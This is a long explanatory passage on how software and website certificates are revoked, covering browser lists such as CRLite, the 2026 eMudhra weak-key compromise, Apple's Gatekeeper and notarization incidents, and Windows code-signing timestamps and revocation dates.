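No one can keep a short-lived certificate trusted by blocking messages, because browsers reject it once it expires. However, the website then depends on every renewal working. If the CA has an outage that lasts longer than the time left on a certificate, the website goes down.

Neither method transfers easily to installed software. A website's server can fetch a new answer or certificate every few days, but a program on someone's disk keeps the signature it came with. Software publishers also add trusted timestamps so that their programs still run after the certificate expires. A publisher could leave out the timestamp and send every device a freshly signed copy each week. Any copy that wasn't replaced would then stop working by default, even on a computer that no recall message could reach, but this would also cut off honest customers who had been offline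 for a week.

### Lists that browser makers send out

Browser makers can also deliver revocations through the updates that browsers already check for. In 2011, after a CA issued fraudulent certificates for public websites, Mozilla released new versions of Firefox that recognised and blocked them. The CA had already revoked the certificates, but Mozilla didn't rely on the ordinary checks to protect its users. The new block protected only people who installed the update.

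Since 2015 Firefox has instead downloaded a separate list, OneCRL, which it can apply without an update or a restart. OneCRL mostly covers revoked intermediate certificates. There are few intermediates and CAs seldom revoke one, so a complete list stays small. Mozilla collects these revocations about once a month and adds urgent cases by hand. OneCRL can also include certificates that the CA has not revoked.

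Chrome has a similar list, CRLSets, which contains selected revocations. Both lists are on the device before the user visits a site, so an attacker cannot defeat the check by blocking a single request. The attacker would have to keep the browser from updating its list for as long as the attack lasted. A computer that has been offline for a month, however, will still be using a month-old list.

Neither OneCRL nor CRLSets was meant to contain every revoked website certificate. Mozilla's newer system, CRLite, comes much closer. It has been on by default since Firefox 137 on Windows, Mac and Linux. It works like this:

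1. Mozilla collects the website certificates recorded in Certificate Transparency logs, which are public registers of the certificates that CAs issue.
2. It gets the CAs' CRLs and works out which of these certificates they have revoked.
3. It compresses the result into a small file.
4. Firefox downloads changes to the file every 12 hours and looks up certificates on the user's own computer, so nobody else learns which sites the user visits.

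The compression relies on Mozilla knowing about the valid certificates as well as the revoked ones. If CAs have revoked ten of 1,000 certificates, a first filter catches all ten, but because it is so compact it also catches about ten valid ones. Mozilla can run the filter on all 1,000 to find these errors, then build a second filter that only has to separate the ten revoked certificates from the ten valid ones. In the real system, a full file is about 4 MB for four million revocations, or roughly one byte each, compared with 75 bytes in the CRLs.

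Mozilla compared the amounts of data in August 2025:

| Method | Data per day | Revoked certificates covered | How often it updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Downloading every CRL daily | 300 MB | About 4 million | Daily |
| Chrome's CRLSets | 600 kB | About 35,000 | Daily |
| Firefox's CRLite | 300 kB on average | About 4 million | Every 12 hours |

Mozilla is comparing its own product with a competitor's, and the two companies had different aims. Covering 1% of revocations could be enough if Chrome's staff chose the dangerous ones, but Mozilla objects that they can't do so reliably. CAs give no reason for about half of all revocations, and some of those probably involve stolen keys that the website's owner didn't want to draw attention to. The reasons CAs do give are often ambiguous. This is a strong argument for covering every revocation, at least now that the full list takes less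 data than the selected one.

CRLite can't give a reliable answer about a certificate issued since the last update. An older plan on MozillaWiki was to fall back on stapling or OCSP for these certificates, usually for less than a day. CRLite also depends on CAs declaring where their revocation lists are. According to eMudhra's *CRL URL Mismatch Between CCADB Disclosure and Issued Certificates*, an outsider noticed in December 2025 that some list addresses in eMudhra's valid certificates were missing from the shared database that browser makers use. The lists themselves were available, but a browser maker that relied on the database might not have found them.

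CRLite has let Firefox give up much of its use of OCSP. Mozilla scheduled Firefox 142 to end OCSP checks for domain-validated certificates, for which the CA confirms only that the applicant controls the web address. The industry's rules no longer require CAs to run OCSP servers for website certificates, and by August 2025 several large CAs had announced plans to phase theirs out. Mozilla cites the loss of privacy from OCSP checks as the main reason for moving away from them. The old CRLs have become more important as a result, although it is now the browser maker that downloads them.

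### The eMudhra compromise as a timed test

In October 2026 the browser makers had to block several intermediate certificates in a hurry. A researcher known only as Wayne had discovered that anyone could work out the private keys of eight eMudhra intermediates, six for website certificates and two for code signing.

eMudhra's eight private keys were easy to guess because they were all numbers below 256, and one was 4. In the type of cryptography that eMudhra used, a private key is a number *d*, and the public key is *d* × *G*, where *G* is a publicly known point on a curve. Computing the public key from *d* is easy, but the only practical way to find *d* from the public key is to try possible values. A proper key of this kind is a random number of 384 binary digits, which leaves about 10¹¹⁵ possibilities, too many to guess. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked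 in milliseconds*, recovered all eight keys on a laptop in less than a second by computing 1 × *G*, 2 × *G* and so on until the result matched each public key.

Anyone with one of the six website keys could issue a certificate for any website, and browsers would accept its signature. Wayne proved the problem was real by signing a short message with each key. The browser makers could check those signatures in moments instead of spending days deciding whether to believe the report.

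The times below come from the browser makers' statements, except the time of Chrome's block, which comes from The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since that company's report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 17, 18:05 | Chrome's security team receives the report | |
| October 17, 19:45 | Chrome has a CRLSets block in place | 1 hour 40 minutes |
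| October 17, 20:06 | Mozilla receives the report | |
| October 17, 22:59 | Mozilla finishes sending the block through OneCRL | 2 hours 53 minutes |

Both browser makers acted very quickly for a Saturday evening. Neither had to wait for eMudhra or for users to install an update. According to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), the block protected Chrome's users "immediately," without a restart.

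"Immediately" can only apply to browsers that had received the new list. Mozilla describes CRLSets as delivered daily, so some copies of Chrome may have received theirs hours later, and a computer that was off on Saturday night received nothing until someone turned it on. The timings show when the companies published their blocks, but not how many browsers had the list an hour or a day later.

eMudhra and Sectigo had each signed a certificate for each of the eight keys, so if Chrome had blocked only eMudhra's certificates, devices would still have trusted Sectigo's. Chrome blocked the public keys themselves, which covered both sets.

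The browser makers could act so fast partly because the block did almost no harm to legitimate sites. No website certificate issued under the six intermediates had appeared in the public logs. Chrome requires certificates to be in those logs, so the block didn't cut its users off from any sites. For the same reason, a forged certificate would not have worked in Chrome with its normal settings, or in other browsers with the same requirement.

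Chrome was much slower to act when real customers were involved. eMudhra had another root certificate, with websites that depended on it, and it didn't convince Google that its other keys were safe. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates under this root, meaning those first logged after November 16. Older ones would keep working. That was a month after the first report, compared with 100 minutes for intermediates that no website needed. (When a CA has to revoke certificates that many sites use, it often asks for more time.)

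By far the longest delay came before anyone reported the weak keys. eMudhra had created them in April 2025, and for about 18 months anyone who tried could have guessed them. Eleven months before the discovery, somebody suggested a suitable test to Hanno, the developer of badkeys, a tool that searches for insecure keys. He recalls in *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key* (2026) that he thought it was a good idea and wrote a script that generated keys for values up to 16. This put one of eMudhra's private keys on his laptop. He regularly scanned the certificates that contained the matching public key, but he hadn't added the new keys to the scan. Doing so in November 2025 would probably have cut the exposure from 18 months to about seven.

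The faulty CRLs of May 2025, which also involved six intermediates, may have been an even earlier clue. Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* reports that eMudhra blamed a script error that had created the weak keys alongside proper ones. If the certificates contained the weak public keys while eMudhra signed the lists with the proper private keys, the signatures would have failed just as they did. This is a guess, but Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* entry on the compromise links to the earlier incident.

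### Programs that don't read the browsers' lists

eMudhra revoked all eight intermediates, but that had no effect on software that never checks for revocation. Helme points out that most programs other than browsers trust a file of root certificates on the disk and, by default, look up neither revocations nor the public logs. They include common tools for downloading files and installing software. Many of these fetch a program over an encrypted connection and run it without checking a separate signature. An attacker who could intercept the connection and forge the website's certificate could therefore install malicious software on the computer.

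Programs written in Go, a programming language from Google, are a good example of how slowly a block can reach such software. Go's own certificate checker doesn't look up revocations or read the browsers' lists. The Go team had to add the eight keys to the checker's code, which it did in an emergency release on October 20. A Go program normally carries its own copy of the checker, so the block reaches users in several stages:

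1. The Go team releases a new version of the language's tools.
2. The developers of each program rebuild it with that version.
3. They publish the rebuilt program.
4. Users install it.

Some developers rebuilt their programs the same day, according to The Hacker News' *Go Issues Emergency Update Blocking Eight CA Keys Over Undisclosed Security Concerns* (2026). A program that nobody maintains will never get the block. The Go team took three days to issue the update, but it could be months or years before most Go programs refuse the eight keys, and no central server records how many do.

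The block in Go is also harder to undo. It cannot be turned off, and it seems to apply even when a company has deliberately set its program to trust one of the blocked keys. A browser maker that blocks the wrong certificate can correct its list within hours, but a mistake in Go's code would stay in every program built with it until its developers rebuilt it.

Operating system vendors acted after the browsers and before Go. Apple blocked the intermediates on October 19 and Microsoft on October 20, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Jackson, 2026), a page of advice by a Mozilla engineer. Helme wrote that Wayne had told both companies on October 17, so they would have taken about two and three days respectively. They may have taken longer than the browsers because their blocks affect many more kinds of software.

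Even a block in the operating system doesn't cover every program on a computer. When Jackson published his page on October 20, macOS refused the intermediates, but its bundled copy of curl, a tool for downloading files, still accepted them because it used a separate file of trusted roots that Apple hadn't updated. Fixes were available for Ubuntu, Python and Rust but still pending for Node.js and Composer, two tools that web developers use. On October 30 Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) described parts of the internet as still exposed.

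Software that couldn't block single intermediates could take the cruder step of distrusting the root above them. Mozilla did this on October 20 in the list of trusted CAs that it maintains for Firefox and that many other programs copy. Jackson acknowledged in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that some servers would become unreachable for users of those other programs until the servers switched to new certificates. He also noted that software which reliably checks revocation and rejects certificates it can't check needed no fix, since eMudhra had already revoked the intermediates. This policy, hard-fail, would have been enough in this emergency, although it causes a lot of trouble in ordinary use.

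The damage to eMudhra's customers grew as companies withdrew trust more widely. People reported that two Indian government websites would no longer load in Firefox, and Mozilla's staff filed both reports under the eMudhra case. eMudhra left the global website certificate business within a week of the first report. In November, Microsoft withdrew its trust and eight more of the company's intermediate authorities lost their certificates, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*.

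### The two code-signing keys

Only the two code-signing intermediates in the eMudhra case directly concern installed programs. Their keys were just as weak, at 66 and 237. Anyone who guessed one could have issued a code-signing certificate in any publisher's name and used it to sign malware.

Chrome left the two code-signing authorities out of its block because, when it checks a website, it already rejects any chain that runs through an intermediate restricted to code signing. Mozilla's emergency entries likewise covered six intermediates. Go blocked all eight keys, but Go programs use its certificate checker mostly for connections to servers, so the block doesn't prevent a computer from running a program signed with a forged certificate. India's cybersecurity agency included both code-signing authorities in its October 21 warning (Kumar, 2026, *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra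 digital certificates*).

The reassuring evidence from the public logs doesn't cover code signing either, because browsers require logging only for website certificates. eMudhra said it had found no evidence of misuse, but a forger who had worked out a key could have issued certificates on any computer without leaving a trace in eMudhra's systems.

Chrome's 100 minutes and Firefox's 173 are evidence of how fast a company can publish a block to software it controls. They don't measure how fast a program can be recalled, because a browser that refuses to connect to a website doesn't stop programs already on the disk.

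## Revoking a developer's certificate on Apple devices

Developers who distribute Mac software outside the App Store sign it with a Developer ID certificate. When Apple revokes a developer's certificate, Macs can block that developer's programs from opening, even ones people have used for years. Apple is unusually well placed to do this because it issues the certificates itself.

Since Catalina, released in 2019, macOS has also required notarization by default. The developer sends Apple a copy of the finished program, and an automated system scans it for known malware. If the scan finds none, Apple issues a ticket, which the developer usually attaches to the program before distributing it. The ticket covers only that version of the program, unlike a certificate, which covers everything the developer signs with it.

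### What a Mac checks when someone opens a program

Gatekeeper, the part of macOS that vets software, makes its fullest checks when someone first opens a downloaded program. Downloads normally have a quarantine flag, which triggers these checks and a request for the user's approval. Howard Oakley, a Mac developer and writer, reconstructed the rest of the sequence from system logs in The Eclectic Light Company's *How does Ventura check an app's security?* (2023). He opened a notarized program that the Mac had never run before:

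1. XProtect, the built-in antivirus program, scanned the program's files for patterns found in known malware.
2. Gatekeeper looked up the program's notarization with Apple over an encrypted connection.
3. macOS sent an OCSP query to Apple's status server about the developer's certificate.
4. Gatekeeper approved the program and it started, just under half a second after Oakley opened it.

macOS Ventura scanned programs for malware at every launch. Tahoe may skip the scan if the program's signature, notarization and hash are all in order, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Can you disable Gatekeeper and XProtect?* (2026).

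Later launches involve less contact with Apple. Oakley's *How Monterey checks apps and executable code* (Eclectic Light Company, 2022) describes how macOS looks up the program's hash in a database on the Mac and, if it finds a match, doesn't send the hash to Apple again. It then looks for a recent answer about the certificate's status, which it keeps for about 12 hours. If it has none, it queries Apple's server but starts the program without waiting, and may try to connect 40 to 50 times before giving up. A program could therefore start before macOS receives notice of a revocation, and Oakley didn't know what macOS would do then.

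Without an internet connection, an attached ticket still lets Gatekeeper confirm that Apple notarized the program. The certificate query gets no answer, and macOS opens the program anyway (soft-fail). In August 2020, after Apple had mistakenly revoked the certificate of a developer named Charlie Monroe, somebody tested one of Monroe's programs on a clean copy of macOS Mojave. According to a comment under *Apple Remote-Kills Long-time Developer's Apps* on Michael Tsai's blog, the program worked with the network off but no longer ran a minute after the tester turned the network on.

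Macs seem to have once kept a list of revoked certificates on disk. Apple last updated that list in August 2019, and Catalina stopped using it. Updates came no more than once every couple of weeks, so The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* estimated that a revocation could take two weeks or more to reach all active Macs, compared with minutes for an online query. A comment under *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020) on Michael Tsai's blog questioned this account. It suggested that Oakley, who writes The Eclectic Light Company, had confused two of Apple's certificate authorities, because the one for Developer ID certificates doesn't use a certificate revocation list (CRL).

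It is also unclear what replaced the database. In The Eclectic Light Company's *How does your Mac know when Apple revokes a developer certificate?*, Oakley reported a revocation check that macOS initially schedules every three days, and inferred that it updates a new local list. The cases below show that the online query alone can stop installed programs, whether or not such a list exists.

### Revoking a certificate, withdrawing notarization and removing malware

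Apple can also block a single program without revoking the developer's certificate. It issues a revocation ticket, which identifies a file by its hash, and macOS regularly fetches new tickets in the background. Apple's *Skydd mot sabotageprogram i macOS*, the Swedish edition of its guide to malware protection, describes these updates as much more frequent than XProtect's. Revocation tickets also work on programs that Apple never notarized.

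XProtect checks the program itself for patterns, so one rule can detect malware variants that Apple has never seen. It is also the only one of the three measures that removes anything from the Mac.

| Apple's measure | What it covers | First launch | Program already in use | Mac without a connection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revoking the certificate | Everything signed with it | Blocked | Blocked after a new query | Program usually opens |
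| Withdrawing notarization | One known file | Blocked | Blocked once the Mac has the revocation ticket | Blocked only if the ticket arrived earlier |
| Adding an XProtect rule | All malware that fits the pattern | Blocked if macOS scans it | Found when rules change or in a periodic scan | Depends on the rules already on the Mac |

When Apple finds new malware, it may use all three methods. Its guide describes a response that takes place over seconds, hours and days, but gives no figures for how many Macs each step reaches in that time.

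There has been some doubt about whether withdrawing notarization stops programs already in use. In 2020 the Mac developer Jeff Johnson found that macOS stored a program's notarization status permanently, and concluded that notarization affected only new installs. Apple's guide now says the company can act on programs that have run before. A test in The Eclectic Light Company's *Launching apps in Sonoma 14.6.1* (2024) supports part of this. Four virtual machines, some with Gatekeeper or other protections turned off, all blocked a sample of the password-stealing malware Atomic Stealer because its hash matched a withdrawn notarization. But this was a first launch, so the test doesn't show whether withdrawal stops a program someone has been using.

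In August 2020, researchers found that Apple had notarized Shlayer, a common program that inserts advertisements into web pages. Apple said it had "revoked the identified variant, disabled the developer account, and revoked the associated certificates," according to MacRumors' *Apple's Notarization Process Repeatedly Approved Malware for Mac* (2020). ITPro's *Common malware slipped past the macOS notarization process twice* reported that the malware then got through notarization again. Intego, a Mac security company, pointed out that revocation doesn't necessarily help Macs that are already infected or stop the malware's maker from opening a new developer account.

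Users can override Gatekeeper, according to Apple's documentation, but mostly for programs that lack notarization or come from an unidentified developer. Apple's *Safely open apps on your Mac* explains how to open those programs, but not ones with a revoked certificate, which macOS warns "will damage your computer." In August 2026, Oakley found that even turning off Gatekeeper's assessments in Tahoe only allowed signed programs that Apple hadn't notarized.

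People with some technical knowledge can still get around a revoked certificate. The commenter who tested Monroe's program replaced its signature with an "ad hoc" one, and the program ran again. An ad hoc signature names no developer, so macOS has no developer certificate to check. XProtect might still catch malware signed this way, since its rules don't depend on the certificate. But an owner can probably keep using a harmless program, or a harmful one that XProtect doesn't recognise, by running a single command.

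### The outage of November 12, 2020

Apple released macOS Big Sur on November 12, 2020. That day, Mac users around the world found that programs took minutes to open or didn't open at all, and some Macs became almost unusable. The problem also affected the older Catalina and Mojave systems, so people who hadn't installed anything new had no obvious explanation. Some restarted their computers or suspected a hardware fault.

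Apple (2020) published a timeline in an incident report to Mozilla, which requires such reports from certificate authorities. At 11:54 a.m. Pacific time, the number of successful OCSP queries began to fall. Apple's monitoring didn't raise an alert until 12:46 p.m. because it didn't cover all regions properly. At 12:50, staff traced the fault to Apple's content delivery network, the servers worldwide that pass on the answers. The service began to recover at 1:05 and was back to normal at 1:43.

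By this account the outage lasted 109 minutes, and Apple's certificate team had no alert for 52 of them. Apple estimated that the outage affected about 60% of traffic. Users remembered it lasting several hours, which is plausible if they include the time they spent looking for the cause. Adam Engst, publisher of the Mac newsletter TidBITS, thought the number of people affected "must have been millions," but nobody has published a count.

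Soft-fail did not prevent this because it takes effect only once a query has failed. The server was still reachable but extremely slow, so macOS kept waiting for an answer. Johnson found that programs opened normally if he blocked the server's address with a firewall or disconnected from the internet. A two-second limit like Firefox's would have made the outage a minor nuisance.

Blocking the server was harder in Big Sur. Apple no longer let third-party firewalls block the process that makes the queries, so users had to edit the hosts file, which maps server names to network addresses. Some found that this could also break the Mac App Store, because Apple ran other services at the same address.

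Apple later said that, besides the fault in its delivery network, a server setting had prevented Macs from storing answers about Developer ID certificates, so they had to query the server more often. Within days, Johnson noticed that Apple had extended how long Macs kept an answer from five minutes to half a day. By the end of January 2021, Apple had also expanded its monitoring and arranged for other companies' delivery networks to share the load.

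Keeping the server's answers longer makes Macs less dependent on it but also slows recalls. If a Mac finds a program's certificate valid at 8 a.m. and Apple revokes it at 9 a.m., the Mac may keep accepting it until 8 p.m. Oakley was describing the shorter limit when he wrote that Macs could block software within minutes of a revocation. Starting programs before the answer arrives, as Monterey does, has a similar drawback.

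### The privacy complaint and Apple's promises

The outage drew attention to how much Apple could learn from these queries. That day, the security researcher Jeffrey Paul published an essay, "Your Computer Isn't Yours," arguing that Macs were reporting their owners' activities to Apple. The queries were also unencrypted.

The queries identified the developer's certificate, not the exact program, contrary to early reports. A certificate reveals less when the developer has many products, as Adobe does. But EFF pointed out that the Tor Project makes almost nothing for ordinary users except Tor Browser, which people use to hide their web activity. Anyone who saw a query about Tor's certificate could be fairly sure that the person was opening Tor Browser.

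Apple replied on November 16 by updating a support page. It wrote that it had never combined data from the checks with information about users or their devices, and that it did not use the data to learn what individuals were running. It also made four commitments, three of them for the following year:

| Commitment | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Stop logging users' internet addresses and delete those collected | Apple states that it no longer logs them, which outsiders can't verify |
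| Encrypt the certificate queries | Kept by March 2022 |
| Protect against server failure | Apparently kept, through extra delivery networks, longer storage of answers and background queries |
| Let users opt out | Not kept |

The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple should help Ukraine by fulfilling its promises* (2022) confirmed the encryption in Monterey and Big Sur, though Oakley could find no announcement of it from Apple. Apple never added the opt-out, and by September 26, 2023 it had deleted the whole list of planned changes from the support page, according to *Apple Memory Holes OCSP Preference* (2023) on Michael Tsai's blog. The current page doesn't mention an opt-out, and Oakley found no direct way to turn off Gatekeeper in Tahoe in August 2026.

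There is a reasonable case against letting users opt out of revocation checks. Some would do it to protect their privacy, but scammers could talk others into it, and anyone who opted out would miss every later revocation. That doesn't excuse Apple for promising the setting and then quietly deleting the promise. Pixel Envy's *Apple Memory Holes Promise of OCSP Preference* (2023) calls the privacy complaint misguided but still criticises the missing setting.

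Sending Macs a complete list of revoked certificates would be better. Helme suggested something like Firefox's CRLite, which would let a Mac check certificates without revealing what its owner was opening, and would keep working during a server outage. Apple already sends revocation tickets for individual programs, so the approach is feasible on a Mac.

### Facebook and Google lose their internal apps

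On iPhones, a revoked certificate is harder to get around, because iOS requires all executable code to be signed with an Apple-issued certificate. Most apps come through the App Store, but Apple also gives companies enterprise certificates for distributing apps to their own employees.

In January 2019 reporters found that Facebook had used its enterprise certificate to distribute an app called Facebook Research to the public. The company paid teenagers $20 a month in gift cards to install the app, which gave Facebook access to their phone and web activity (Engadget, 2019). Some users were as young as 13.

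Apple responded by revoking Facebook's enterprise certificates, which also stopped apps unrelated to the research. On the morning of Wednesday, January 30, employees found that their apps for transport, ordering lunch and testing new software no longer worked, according to TidBITS's *Apple Shuts Down Facebook's Internal Apps Due to Flagrant Policy Violations* (2019). Gruber (2019), an Apple commentator, wrote that thousands of people used these apps, and thought Apple had probably told Facebook of its decision on Tuesday evening. Neither company said when the certificates were revoked, but if Apple revoked them that evening, the apps stopped overnight.

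Facebook announced on Thursday that Apple had restored its certification, roughly a day after the apps failed. Facebook was still getting them running again. The public versions of its apps were unaffected.

Google had distributed a market research app in the same way, and Apple blocked Google's employee-only apps later that week. *Apple Makes Nice With Google and Facebook* (Meyer, 2019) reports that both companies could use their employee-only apps again by February 1. These reports are less clear about exactly how long Google's apps were blocked.

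Facebook and Google had broken the terms of the enterprise program, and Apple had good reason to stop the research apps. But revoking the certificates also disabled harmless internal apps, such as one for ordering lunch. The revocation worked as a penalty because it interrupted employees' work, and it pushed two very large companies to settle the matter within days.

### HP's printers and Charlie Monroe's apps

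On October 23, 2020, Mac users with HP printers began seeing warnings that parts of their printer software would damage their computers, and many could no longer print or scan. The software was harmless, but HP had asked Apple to revoke a certificate, apparently without realising that some older printer drivers still depended on it. HP told The Register, a technology news site, that it had "unintentionally revoked credentials on some older versions of Mac drivers."

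Apple withdrew the revocation during the night of October 24 to 25, according to an update in The Eclectic Light Company's *Why have my HP printers stopped working?* (2020). That was one to two days after the first reports. Oakley cited the case as evidence that revocations reached Macs within minutes, but the time of the revocation isn't public, so nobody can calculate the delay. There is also no count of affected users.

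The reversal didn't repair every Mac. Mr. Macintosh (2020), a website for Mac administrators, found that the main HP program now passed its certificate check, but many users still got errors from other parts of the software. HP published repair instructions on October 27. Some owners had to delete and reinstall the HP software, and others switched to AirPrint, Apple's driverless printing system, which many older printers don't support.

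The revocation affected Catalina and Mojave, but there were no reports of problems on the older High Sierra. Oakley suggested that the versions relied on different revocation databases. In Monroe's case, however, one user reported that a newly downloaded installer wouldn't open even on High Sierra. Perhaps High Sierra looked up certificates online for new downloads but not for software already in use. If so, Apple's recall would have missed the installed copies on every Mac still running High Sierra.

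In August 2020, Apple's malware detection wrongly classified Downie 4, a program Monroe had written, as malicious and triggered the revocation of his certificate. All his Mac apps stopped opening, including ones Apple had no reason to suspect. Apple gave him no warning or explanation.

Apple reinstated Monroe's developer account after almost 24 hours, but copies signed with the old certificate apparently remained blocked. In a message Monroe published on August 12, about a week later, Apple said it had reversed the revocation and that the apps would work again once Macs refreshed their stored record of the certificate's status, typically within two hours. Monroe worried more about his reputation than about a day's lost sales, because his customers had seen macOS warnings that his apps would damage their computers.

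### The cost of one company controlling every step

Apple can act quickly because it doesn't need other companies to cooperate. Its staff or automated systems identify the malware, its certificate authority revokes the certificate, and its operating system enforces the revocation. When eMudhra revoked its weak intermediate certificates, many programs kept trusting them until other companies changed their software.

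Because Apple acts as its own certificate authority, nobody outside the company can catch a mistake before it takes effect. An independent authority might have asked why a long-established developer was suddenly distributing malware. Monroe's apps went offline because of one faulty detection rule, and he believed publicity may have helped him get his account back. A less well-known developer might have waited longer.

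Some steps can be slow even under central control. iMore's *Apple addresses Mac privacy concerns, promises new encrypted protocol* reported that Apple can revoke a certificate if its developer thinks somebody has compromised it. But during the Monroe dispute, another developer complained that developers had no telephone number to report a stolen Developer ID certificate and no way to revoke one themselves. A thief could keep signing malware while the developer tried to reach someone at Apple.

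Apple could reduce these risks without giving up control. One proposal on Tsai's blog was to require two people to approve each revocation. For an established developer, this would take minutes, and it would probably have kept Monroe's apps working. In an emergency, Apple could first withdraw the suspicious program's notarization, which would leave the developer's other programs working while staff investigated.

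Another proposal was a public record of which developers Apple has blocked and why, which would not slow a recall. Outsiders now learn of mistaken revocations only when a developer or enough users complain publicly, so they can't tell whether Monroe's case was a rare accident or one of many.

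## Revoking code-signing certificates on Windows

On Windows, several companies share the work that Apple does alone. Microsoft writes the operating system and its code-signing standard, Authenticode, but most publishers buy their certificates from independent certificate authorities (CAs). If somebody steals a publisher's key, the CA that issued the certificate has to learn of the theft, revoke the certificate and choose the date from which signatures made with it are invalid.

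Revocation is also weaker on Windows than on a Mac. macOS refuses to open a program whose certificate has been revoked, whereas Windows treats it as unsigned and warns that the publisher is unknown, according to Kim and colleagues. The user can usually run it anyway. By default, Windows checks an ordinary program's signature before running it only if the program came from a network or asks for administrator rights, as Kotzias, Matic and colleagues explained in *Certified PUP* (2015). An installed program that doesn't need those rights may therefore keep running without another check.

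Windows is stricter about apps in its MSIX package format, which need a valid signature to work, and companies can set their computers to run only signed programs. In both cases, revoking a certificate can stop a program much as it does on a Mac. Otherwise, revocation mainly replaces a prompt that names a verified publisher with a more alarming one.

### How a timestamp keeps an old signature valid

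Code-signing certificates expire fairly quickly. In February 2026 DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities, cut its maximum term from 39 months to 459 days to comply with a new industry rule, according to its *Moving to 459-day validity for public Code Signing certificates*. People often use a program for much longer than that, and an installed copy keeps its original signature.

Trusted timestamps solve this problem by proving that the publisher signed the program while the certificate was still valid. They work like this:

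1. The publisher signs the program as usual.
2. The signing tool contacts a timestamping authority, a service that many CAs run, and sends it a hash of the signature.
3. The timestamping authority adds the current time and signs the hash and the time together with its own key.
4. The signing tool stores the result in the program file.

When Windows later checks the program, it compares the timestamp with the certificate's start and end dates. If the timestamp falls between them, Windows accepts the signature indefinitely unless the CA revokes the certificate. The publisher can't backdate a signature, because the timestamping authority supplies the time.

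Malware authors can timestamp their signed files as easily as anyone else. Kotzias and colleagues found that timestamping services were free and didn't require a login. In their collection of malicious and unwanted programs, 42% of the signed files had a timestamp.

Timestamps make revocation far more important for programs than for websites. A stolen website certificate becomes useless when it expires, even if nobody notices the theft. But if a thief signs and timestamps malware the day before a code-signing certificate expires, the signature can remain valid for decades. The new 459-day limit gives thieves less time to sign new files but doesn't affect files they have already signed. CAs therefore have to keep publishing revocations for code-signing certificates long after the certificates expire.

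### Choosing the effective revocation date

When a CA revokes a code-signing certificate, it also sets an effective revocation date. A timestamped program stays valid if the publisher signed it before that date and becomes invalid if the publisher signed it on or after that date. The effective date can be months before the day on which the CA publishes the revocation. (Programs without a timestamp are simpler. In tests by Kotzias and colleagues, revocation invalidated all of them, whenever the publisher had signed them.)

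Suppose that a CA issues a certificate on January 10. A thief copies the key and uses it to sign malware on March 12 and again on June 20. The owner, who hasn't noticed the theft, signs a legitimate program on May 5. All three files have timestamps. In July the CA learns of the theft and has to pick a date:

| File | Signed | Effective from June 1 | Effective from March 12 | Effective from January 10 |
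| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malware | March 12 | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Legitimate program | May 5 | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Malware | June 20 | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |

If the CA sets the revocation date to June 1, the malware signed in March keeps its valid signature, even though the certificate is on the CA's list of revoked certificates. Setting the date to January 10, the day the certificate was issued, is a hard revocation, which invalidates everything ever signed with the certificate. Any later date is a soft revocation. A soft revocation from March 12 would invalidate the signatures on both malicious files and spare anything the owner signed in January or February.

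The CA can set only one cutoff date, so it can't block the malware signed in March without also blocking the harmless program signed in May. This conflict is common. In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that 77.78% of stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless programs after the theft. Their owners probably didn't know that anyone else had the key.

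Kotzias and colleagues proposed hard revocation in 2015, after their tests showed that timestamped malware could pass Windows' checks even when the CA had revoked the certificate. They argued that soft revocation makes sense only if somebody stole the key from an honest publisher. A criminal who bought a certificate from a CA has no legitimate programs to protect. The criminal can also sign a large stock of malware before releasing any of it, so a soft revocation dated to the malware's discovery would leave all of it valid.

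Hard revocation requires no new software, since the CA only has to enter the date of issue as the revocation date. But the entry then no longer shows researchers when the CA learned about the problem. Criminals might also try to avoid hard revocation by reporting their own certificates as stolen, hoping the CA would choose a later date and leave the signatures on their older malware valid.

CAs were slow to adopt the idea. Of 5,410 revoked certificates that Kim and colleagues examined, CAs had used hard revocation for only 17.2%. In 132 cases, the effective date fell after the certificate expired. Those revocations had no effect on properly timestamped programs, because those programs had to be signed before the certificate expired.

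### How many abused certificates nobody has noticed

A CA can't revoke a certificate for signing malware until somebody finds the malware. To estimate how many such certificates had gone undetected in 2017, Kim and colleagues used mark-recapture, a method biologists use to count wild animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. If a tenth of the next catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

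In the study, the two catches were certificates that had signed malware in Symantec's records and in VirusTotal, the service that collects antivirus verdicts. If Symantec saw *n₁* certificates, VirusTotal saw *n₂* and both saw *p* of them, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / p

As an invented example, if Symantec's collection had 60 certificates and VirusTotal's had 50, with ten in both, the estimated total would be 60 × 50 / 10 = 300. The two collections together would contain only 100 different certificates, so another 200 would probably be in use without appearing in either.

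Kim and colleagues repeated this calculation every day from April to September 2017 and averaged the results by week. They estimated that between 1,004 and 1,786 certificates had been used to sign malware and were still unrevoked. On average, the estimate was 2.74 times the number found in the two collections combined.

The method assumes that every certificate is equally likely to appear in a collection and that appearing in one doesn't affect its chance of appearing in the other. Neither is true here. Security companies share malware samples with each other, which increases the overlap *p* and makes the estimate too low. Certificates that attackers use against only a few targets may never appear in either collection. The researchers therefore present their figures as a lower bound, which seems right.

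Even when antivirus companies do detect signed malware, they often detect it weeks after it was signed. In the newer data of Zhao and colleagues, the delay between signing and first detection on VirusTotal averaged 51 days. It averaged 66 days for malware signed with stolen keys and 25 days for malware signed with certificates that criminals had obtained by impersonating a real company. Malware signed with a stolen key may look more trustworthy because the same key has also signed legitimate programs.

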